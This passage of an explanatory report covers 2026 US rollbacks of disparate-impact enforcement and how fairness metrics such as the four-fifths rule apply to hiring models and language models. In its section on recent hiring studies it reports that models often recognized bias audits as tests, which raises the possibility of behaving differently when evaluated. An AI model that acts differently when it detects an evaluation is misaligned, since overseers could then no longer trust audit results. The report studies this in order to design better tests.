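- On June 9 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its approach to disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) says the department linked this opinion to the executive order.
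- On July 6 the EEOC repealed its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action.
- On July 23 the Education Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which it had used most notably to challenge school discipline policies. The change took effect at once, without public comment.
- On July 31 a rule took effect that removed the Uniform Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. The Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, which issued it, still requires hiring tests to be job-related.
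- By early August the Federal Trade Commission had also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC has been preparing to repeal them too. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency's plans for 2026 include a final rule withdrawing its interpretation of the Guidelines, projected for November 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines, which fit the description better than anything else on the EEOC's list and match the timing. On October 28, the EEOC withdrew separate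 guidance from 2012 on arrest and conviction records. The White House review appears to be the latest reported step in repealing the Uniform Guidelines.

The EEOC says its repeal of the Guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them, so they could remain in use elsewhere in the federal government. According to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), the White House renewed approval on June 24 for the record collection the Guidelines require, extending it until June 2029, even though the Office of Legal Counsel had called the Guidelines unconstitutional two weeks earlier.

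### What an agency can and cannot withdraw

An agency can withdraw its own guidance and stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal a statute.

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies' disparate impact cases | The president and the agencies | Agencies are giving them up |
| Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | The agencies that adopted them | EEOC repeal in preparation |
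| Annual reports to the EEOC on workers' race and sex | The EEOC, after public comment | EEOC has proposed ending them |
| Disparate impact claims under Title VII, including private lawsuits | Congress, or courts through interpretation | In force |
| State discrimination law | State lawmakers and courts | In force, with differences between states |

When an agency withdraws a rule, the effect depends on the statute behind it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, but never into Title VI. The Education Department therefore removed more protection for students when it dropped the doctrine from its regulations than the EEOC can remove for job applicants. Title VII also gives the EEOC little power to make binding rules. In its statement of regulatory plans, the EEOC says this power covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was always an agency's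 interpretation of the statute.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion doesn't end private or state-law claims. It also doesn't cover age discrimination, which has its own statute, and courts review laws that distinguish by age less strictly than laws that distinguish by race. A developer who finds an impact ratio of 0.76 between older and younger applicants therefore can't assume that the opinion applies.

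Withdrawing guidance can make an employer's position riskier. According to Ogletree Deakins, the Guidelines gave employers an accepted method for proving that a test is job-related. After a repeal, employers would still have to prove this, but without an official method for doing so. The repeal of the affirmative action guidelines had a similar effect. According to DirectEmployers, employers could defend themselves by showing that they had relied on those guidelines in good faith, but that defense doesn't cover anything they do after the repeal. Former EEOC leaders have called the June opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

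In response, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* on September 17, 2026. They say that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change protections under state law, and that their states' laws cover unjustified disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. California and Illinois signed the guidance, but Colorado and New Jersey did not. A missing signature doesn't show that a state's law is weaker, so a developer has to check each state's statutes.

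Some states are also expanding their rules. The law firm Jackson Lewis lists pay reporting requirements in California and Illinois, a Massachusetts law on reporting workforce demographics, and emerging state regulation of AI in employment. At the local level, New York City requires bias audits.

### The dispute over disparate impact liability

Opponents of disparate impact liability argue that it pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than others, so an employer who fears liability has to watch how its practices affect each racial group and adjust those practices. It sees the New Haven case as an example of a trap the law creates for employers, since the fire department tried to avoid one kind of discrimination lawsuit and lost another.

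The Office of Legal Counsel adds that the Guidelines make it expensive for an employer to justify a test with a study comparing its results with job performance, because the employer has to document 34 "essential" items. Changing the test's racial results may be cheaper than completing the study. The Office also argues that employers often can't tell whether they need a study until they have analyzed their results by race.

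EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas makes a related argument that requiring the annual workforce reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact as a way to detect intentional discrimination. It would presume that common requirements, such as aptitude tests and high school diplomas, are job-related. Duke Power defended the same kinds of requirements in the 1971 case that established the doctrine, and lost. Under the new reading, a practice could create liability only if it had no plausible connection to the job.

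Supporters reply that a barrier that serves no purpose can deny people opportunities, whether or not anyone meant to exclude them. The attorneys general stress that the law prohibits only unjustified impacts, and that a business's particular needs can justify a gap. They argue that removing unnecessary barriers benefits everyone and doesn't set one group against another. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told the Associated Press that an unnecessary barrier that excludes people by race has "essentially the same impact" as explicit exclusion. Pillera also expects school districts to be more likely to keep such policies if they know the Education Department won't investigate.

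Both sides accept that unequal results can help expose hidden intent. They disagree about barriers that nobody intended, which are especially likely when a model learns its own rules. Suppose a hiring model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. Women have more gaps on average, the gaps don't predict performance in this job, and nobody at the company has noticed. The attorneys general would regard this as unlawful unless the employer could justify it. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer would probably win, because a link between work history and performance is plausible.

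The two sides also disagree about how employers respond to liability. Supporters of the doctrine expect them to look for better tests, which would remove barriers, while opponents fear they will adjust the numbers instead. The New Haven case shows that employers can feel pressure to do so, but not how common that pressure is. Vendors of hiring models who remove inputs until the impact ratio passes also give the opponents some support, although such a vendor still applies one model to everybody. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that defense because it regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

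The finding that equally accurate models can have different disparities supports the attorneys general's claim that employers can often remove barriers at little cost. The objection about motive remains, because a developer who picks the model with the smaller racial gap has still considered race.

### One hiring model, four assessments

Suppose groups A and B in the hiring example are racial groups, and the company uses the original model, with its impact ratio of 0.76, in both Illinois and Europe. Four bodies could assess it:

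| Assessor | What the 0.76 ratio means | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC, following the June 2026 opinion | Possible evidence of intent, but not enough alone | Whether the model plausibly serves a business purpose |
| Federal court, in a private lawsuit | A gap that is not significant at the 5% level | More evidence of a gap, then job-relatedness and alternatives |
| Illinois authorities, under state law | A gap that may need a justification | The needs of the business and any less harmful option |
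| European court | A possible "particular disadvantage", with no fixed threshold | Whether the model's accuracy makes the gap proportionate |

The EEOC would probably not pursue the case, because the model clearly predicts performance. A private plaintiff would have trouble because the applicant pool is too small for the gap in selection rates to be statistically significant. With the same rates and a somewhat larger pool, the gap would be significant, and the court could move on to the employer's justification. A company that stopped checking its ratio because the EEOC had lost interest could still lose a lawsuit under the same federal statute.

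The assessors could also disagree about how the company should respond to the gap. The alternative assessment described earlier is equally accurate but has an impact ratio of 0.91, because it selects four more people from group B and four fewer from group A. In Illinois, this alternative would make the original model harder to defend.

The Office of Legal Counsel's position on switching is less clear. It accepts that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative may be hiding discrimination. But its reasoning about motive implies that an employer who switches to narrow the racial gap has discriminated against the four people from group A who lose their places. The opinion doesn't explain how an employer can adopt the alternative for its smaller impact without having that motive.

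Switching assessments before anyone is tested may reduce the legal risk. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it, but it objected when the city discarded the results afterward. A developer is therefore in a stronger position if it compares the two assessments during development, applies one of them to everyone, and records why it considers them equally good predictors. Even then, the Office of Legal Counsel's broader view of motive leaves some risk, and courts have not settled how far the Constitution limits disparate impact under Title VII.

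### Making an evaluation robust to legal change

One response is to tie the evaluation to the statute instead of the guidance. Title VII's provisions on disparate impact have survived changes of administration since 1991, and no agency can repeal them. But the statute doesn't contain a threshold, so a developer who follows it can still use the three questions, about the gap, its justification and the alternatives, but no longer has the 80% figure that made the regulatory definition attractive.

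Statutes can also change in effect while their wording stays the same. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII. If the Court agreed, disparate impact would remain in the statute's text, but an unexplained gap between groups would carry much less legal weight.

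Another response is to follow the strictest jurisdiction. Ogletree Deakins observes that this jurisdiction increasingly sets the practical minimum for employers that operate in several states. This works well if the rules differ only in how strict they are. If one state required an impact ratio of 0.8 and another required 0.9, a model with a ratio of 0.91 would satisfy both.

Following the strictest rule works less well when rules measure different things. Neither the four-fifths rule nor the test of statistical significance is always stricter, because an employer can pass either and fail the other. Rules can also conflict directly. American employers may need applicants' race to calculate selection rates, while European data protection law generally prevents employers from collecting ethnicity. A change made to meet the strictest rule on unequal outcomes may also violate the strictest rule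 on motive.

The most robust response is to keep enough information to calculate whatever test a future regulator or court may use. The impact ratio alone isn't enough, because it doesn't reflect the number of applicants. If the hiring model had the same selection rates among 1,000 applicants per group instead of 100, its ratio would still be 0.76, but the gap would be 5.4 standard deviations and clearly significant.

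| What the company records | What it can calculate later |
|---|---|
| Applicants and selections by group | Impact ratio with any threshold or reference group, and statistical significance |
| Race and sex for the same person | Results for combinations such as Black women |
| Each applicant's score | Selection rates at other cutoffs, and calibration if outcomes are known |
| The result of each stage of hiring | Gaps that the overall selection rates hide |
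| Later job performance | Predictive parity and evidence of job-relatedness |
| The other models tested and their results | Whether a less discriminatory alternative was available |

Even these records don't allow every test, since the company still can't calculate true positive rates for real applicants. It should also record the model version, date, job and location, because pooling different decisions can hide or create a gap.

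US law still requires some recordkeeping. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on race and sex that it has collected from larger employers since 1966. Employers would still have to "make and keep such records" under federal law, according to *US anti-bias agency moves to end employer reporting* (Wiessner, 2026). The annual reports describe a company's current workforce, so they never gave the EEOC a hiring model's selection rates. A separate EEOC plan would end the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep records that allow them to analyze selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep these records anyway because they may need them to defend against a lawsuit.

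Records can help a plaintiff as well as the employer, and a manager who sees applicants' race could misuse that information. The company can reduce the risk of misuse by storing group data separately and hiding it from everyone who makes hiring decisions. In Europe, an independent organization could hold the data instead, as at the European job platform.

Ogletree Deakins also recommends that lawyers direct the analysis so that attorney-client privilege keeps it confidential. Confidentiality protects the company but prevents customers and applicants from comparing products or checking whether the developer chose a flattering metric. A company that wants public trust would need to publish at least some of its results.

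Because records don't determine which test to apply, the company should also choose a main test in advance and state what would make it change. If it waits for a lawsuit or a change in the law, it can pick whichever test its model passes. For example, it could promise to keep the four-fifths rule until a statute or a binding court decision requires something else, and to report results under both the old and new tests when it switches. The repeal of the Guidelines would not trigger a change, so the company couldn't use it to drop a test its model was failing.

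### Which reasons for deference survive a reversal

Five reasons supported the regulatory definition, and a reversal affects them differently. The argument from public authority depends most on what the government does. The officials withdrawing the guidance answer to an elected president, so a developer who used the four-fifths rule only because public agencies endorsed it has no reason to keep it once they all drop it. Congress's prohibition of unjustified disparate impact has more authority than an agency's opinion and still stands. That prohibition supports checking for gaps and justifying them, but not the 80% figure. If Congress repealed it too, a developer could still think unjustified barriers are wrong, but would have to defend that as a moral view.

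Authority is also harder to identify when governments disagree. Illinois can legislate for jobs in Illinois, but its voters have no special authority over hiring in Texas or France. A company may have good practical reasons to apply the Illinois standard everywhere, but it can't claim to be deferring to the public in each place.

Some legal risk remains, through private lawsuits and state enforcement, but a company can now face it either for reducing a gap between groups or for ignoring one. A company that cares only about liability would need a different policy for each jurisdiction and would have to revise each one as courts ruled.

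The other three reasons depend much less on the government. Customers can still compare impact ratios if vendors calculate them in the same way, although their methods may diverge without an official formula. A metric fixed in advance still makes it harder for a developer to choose a flattering one. Employers can still calculate selection rates without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

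These reasons justify keeping the four-fifths rule as a shared convention even after every agency withdraws it. But they would justify another simple, widely used test of selection rates just as well, so a developer who relies on them is no longer deferring to a regulator.

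## What the choice means for testing language models

The hiring model in the earlier examples had one task, 200 applicants and a record of who was qualified. A general-purpose large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has none of these until someone uses it for a particular decision, so its developer can't calculate its selection rates or most of the theoretical criteria.

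Researchers have mostly turned to the counterfactual test, which needs only two inputs that differ in the person's stated group.

### Two early experiments

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two such tests in 2023. For *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues used survey records of American law students from the 1990s. They turned each record into a request from a law professor deciding whom to admit to a popular class. The request gave the student's race, sex, grades and entrance exam score. The researchers ran each request twice, once with the student labeled Black and once labeled white, and compared the probability that the model would recommend admission.

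The largest model gave Black students a probability 3 percentage points lower on average when it was simply asked the question. When it was also told not to base its recommendation on race or gender, and to reason about how to avoid discrimination before answering, it gave Black students a probability 7 points higher.

The gap also depended on how long the researchers had trained the model on human feedback about its answers. With the instruction and the reasoning, the gap closed after about 200 training steps, and further training made the model increasingly favor Black students. A gap of zero at one point in training therefore doesn't show that the model ignores race.

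Ganguli and colleagues ran a counterfactual test, although they call a zero gap "demographic parity". A test of demographic parity would compare the admission rates of the actual Black and white students in the survey, whose grades and scores may differ. A model that used only exam scores would pass the counterfactual test but could still admit the two groups at very different rates.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, covered many more situations. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They combined the decisions with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups to make 9,450 prompts, which they gave to Claude 2.0.

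Claude 2.0 was more likely to favor women and non-binary people than men, and more likely to favor Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American people than white people. It was less likely to favor people over 60 than younger people. The racial differences were smaller when the prompt gave a name associated with a group instead of stating the person's race, and the difference for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

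Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal removed most of these differences. The model's answers still had a correlation of about 0.92 with its original ones, so the statement hadn't made it answer every question the same way. But the 70 questions had no correct answers, so there was no way to tell whether the decisions had become better or worse.

### How the metric changes the verdict

Tamkin and colleagues measured discrimination in log-odds. The odds of a "yes" are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the discrimination score is the difference between the logarithms of two people's odds:

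score = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the probability for a 60-year-old white man, and p₁ is the probability for the person compared with him. A score of 1.0 means the odds are about 2.7 times as high. The researchers chose this scale because differences between probabilities are hard to see when one is close to 100%.

The four-fifths rule uses the ratio of the rates instead, so the same score can pass or fail depending on how often the model says yes. Suppose we treat the probabilities as approval rates:

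| Baseline approval rate | Rate with a score of 1.0 | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0.43 | Fails |
| 50% | 73% | 0.68 | Fails |
| 80% | 92% | 0.87 | Passes |
| 90% | 96% | 0.94 | Passes |

If the less favored group's approval rate is at least 80%, the ratio can't fall below 0.8, however large the score. In the last row, that group is still about two and a half times as likely to be rejected as the other group, as in the EEOC's arrest-record example.

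Adding the statement that discrimination is illegal lowered the average score to about 0.15. A score of that size would pass the four-fifths rule at any baseline, because the ratio could not fall below 0.86. But this is an average over seven comparisons, so the score for a particular group or decision could be higher.

These ratios compare the model's probabilities of saying "yes", not real selection rates, which are the shares of people approved. A company that always took the more likely answer would approve both a person with a 73% probability and one with a 96% probability, and the gap would disappear. But near 50%, a tiny difference in probability could decide the outcome.

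The people in the prompts are also invented, and each appears with the same qualifications in every group, whereas real groups of applicants usually differ in their qualifications. If the original hiring model never saw an applicant's group, it would treat every matched pair identically and get a ratio of 1.00, but its impact ratio among the real applicants would still be 0.76.

The counterfactual test therefore can't replace the four-fifths rule. It would also miss the model described earlier that penalizes gaps in work history, because both versions of a matched résumé contain the same gaps.

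### Hiring and lending tests from 2025 and 2026

Most recent evaluations still use matched applicants. Economists have long sent employers fictional résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and it is easy to give such résumés to a language model instead. This method rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation for the result.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model decided whether to advance fictional candidates to a phone interview. For race, they compared each model's decisions on 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They made a similar comparison of men and women for 13 of the models.

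The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names and men. None of the models released later significantly favored either, and many favored Black names, women or both. The researchers suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave well may explain the reversal, but did not test this.

The next table gives four of their results. The callback rates are approximate because they are worked back from rounded averages.

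| Model and comparison | Callback rates | Ratio | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), Black / white names | 89.9% / 92.1% | 0.98 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024), men / women | 22.1% / 27.9% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024), white / Black names | 40.5% / 43.5% | 0.93 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026), white / Black names | 77.9% / 78.1% | 1.00 | No |

Of the 27 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, but only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap would fail the four-fifths rule. A developer who used that legal threshold would therefore pass nearly all of these models, although most would fail a strict counterfactual standard because they treated otherwise identical people differently.

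Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even smaller differences in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, asking them to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The callback gap was 0.2 percentage points and the average callback rate was 56%, so the ratio of the lower callback rate to the higher one was above 0.99.

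The models also usually recognized this kind of test. When four applications differed only in names associated with race, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the equal rankings don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference.

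For this reason, Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on applicants of varying quality, which made the test harder to recognize. The order in which applicants were listed affected the rankings at least as much as race or gender did. Their method reliably detected large disparities they had planted in the data, but not the smallest ones, and they warn against treating the result as proof of fairness.

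The format of the question can reverse a result. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) compared how often models selected each of two equally qualified candidates. For software engineering jobs, models selected white applicants more often than Black applicants when they could decline to choose, unlike when they had to pick one. Because the candidates were equally qualified, this comparison is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity, even though the paper reports "selection rates".

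*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to recommend mortgage interest rates for the same fictional applicant, described once as white and once as Black. With a short prompt, the two rates differed, even if only slightly, in 51% of cases. Differences were less frequent when a longer prompt included more financial information. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply directly here because it compares how often groups are selected, and an interest rate is an amount.

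These studies mostly use American racial categories, but companies use the same models worldwide. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), the evidence on caste in India is thin and mixed. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. A developer who tested only the groups in the US Guidelines would not have checked for caste bias.

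### What developers report about bias

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has three sections on bias and integrity, covering political even-handedness, election integrity and a test called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A June 2026 card from Anthropic listed the same three. Neither list includes a separate section on hiring or lending.

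BBQ measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype about age. The bias score is 1 if every answer other than "unknown" fits a stereotype, −1 if every such answer contradicts one, and 0 if there is no bias in either direction.

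Political even-handedness concerns opinions rather than protected groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines it as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's test, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI based its own 500-prompt test on its rules for how ChatGPT should behave, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

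Developers can run both kinds of test without knowing who will use the model or for what. Politics may also have influenced what they measure. Fortune mentions the Trump administration's new procurement rules and the business risk of public complaints about bias. Neither kind of test compares selection rates or error rates between protected groups, so an employer couldn't use the scores to estimate a hiring tool's impact ratio.

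### Whether group criteria carry over to general-purpose models

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap is more than an oversight. It claims that a general-purpose model can't be made fair by even one demanding criterion across all its uses, which goes further than the incompatibility theorems.

A group fairness criterion holds for a particular set of people, such as the defendants in one county. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful model can be fair for every population it might serve. A court can limit a risk score to its own district, but a language model's developer can't predict whom the model will make decisions about.

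A lender should usually ignore protected traits such as gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Removing that information from a language model would make it worse at medicine. Hiding traits wouldn't work anyway, because language models can often infer a person's age, location and gender from their writing.

Anthis and colleagues did not prove their overall claim mathematically, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how far a model could meet these criteria in practice. The problem with populations also affects the simple hiring model, whose impact ratio depended on who applied.

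The argument is strongest against a developer who calls a general-purpose model "fair" without naming a use. It applies to the four-fifths rule as much as to equalized odds. It is much weaker against testing a particular hiring tool, because the employer supplies what the model lacked by writing the prompt, setting the cutoff and receiving the applications. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations for specific contexts.

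### Requiring information instead of outcomes

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) respond to the missing context by proposing to regulate the process instead of the result. They explicitly avoid requirements such as that each group's selection rate be at least 80% of the highest group's. They divide the work between providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it internally.

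Under this proposal, providers would study how their training choices affect fairness in later uses, and disclose which companies use their models. Deployers would disclose what they use the model for, which groups their users belong to and how the system personalizes its answers. They would also test the system before and after release, with both real and artificial data. Some of this information would go only to auditors or regulators, to protect privacy.

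The researchers doubt that providers could simply remove bias at the source. A model trained never to produce racist language might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. Researchers also don't yet understand well how bias in a general model carries over to systems built on it.

New York City's bias audit law has had poor results, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on disclosure. Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability, and they want regulators to require disclosure because market pressure isn't enough.

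Their proposal conflicts with the regulatory definition less than it appears to. They reject fixed outcomes for general-purpose AI because its context is unknown, but acknowledge that laws for a specific field might set them. Hiring is such a field, so an employer could follow their disclosure rules and still use the four-fifths rule to decide when a gap needs investigation.

### Tools assembled from several vendors' parts

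An employer may not know how its own hiring tool works. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe systems in which one vendor's software extracts information from résumés, another's ranks the candidates and the employer sets the cutoff. Each part can seem acceptable on its own while the whole system discriminates.

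The four-fifths rule itself can produce this result. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and a résumé reader and a ranking model each remove some of them:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé reader forwards | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.88 |
| Ranking model selects | 40 of 80 | 30 of 70 | 0.86 |
| Whole system selects | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 |

Both vendors can truthfully report a passing ratio even though the employer's system fails. The vendors might also use different criteria. Sharma and Molamohammadi imagine a résumé reader designed to ignore protected traits, a ranking model designed for demographic parity and a cutoff chosen to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

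If the employer finds a gap, it may be unable to trace the cause, because vendors keep their methods secret and change their software without explaining how the changes affect fairness. The employer is legally responsible but can't alter the vendor's model, and the vendor doesn't control the employer's settings.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the parts separately and together, recording which version made each decision, and agreeing in the contract on who will fix a problem. They reviewed research and laws and did not run an experiment, so they explain how these failures can happen but not how often they do.

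### Who can apply the regulatory definition

The company that uses a model for a decision is usually the one that can apply the regulatory definition. An employer knows who applied and whom it selected, so it can calculate the impact ratio for the whole system even if it can't inspect its parts. It also knows what the job requires, and it needs that information to justify a gap.

A vendor that sells a screening product falls between the employer and the model's developer. It knows the task and may have data from many clients, which helps when each client has too few applicants for a reliable test. But its combined figures can't replace each employer's own, because clients attract different applicants and use different cutoffs.

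Vendors may also face legal claims. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't certify that the model passes the four-fifths rule, but the developer can run counterfactual tests for common uses such as hiring and lending. These would reveal some unequal treatment before any employer relies on the model. Given Vohra and Ravikiran's results, the developer should use several question formats, disguise some of the tests and plant known disparities to check that the method can detect them. It should publish the approval rates along with any discrimination score, because the four-fifths ratio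 can't be calculated from the score alone. It can also tell deployers when it changes the model, so they know when to retest. If the developer sells its own hiring product, it also takes on the vendor's duties.

Language models make it easier to look for a less discriminatory alternative, because an employer can rewrite the prompt without training a new model and compare the versions on the same applications. This also makes d-hacking easier, so the employer should check the final prompt on applications that weren't used in the comparison. In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to ignore race, combined with reasoning about fairness, produced a 7-point preference for Black students. An employer whose prompt had a similar effect could improve its impact ratio by treating applicants differently because of race, which is a reason to run a counterfactual test on the final prompt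 too.
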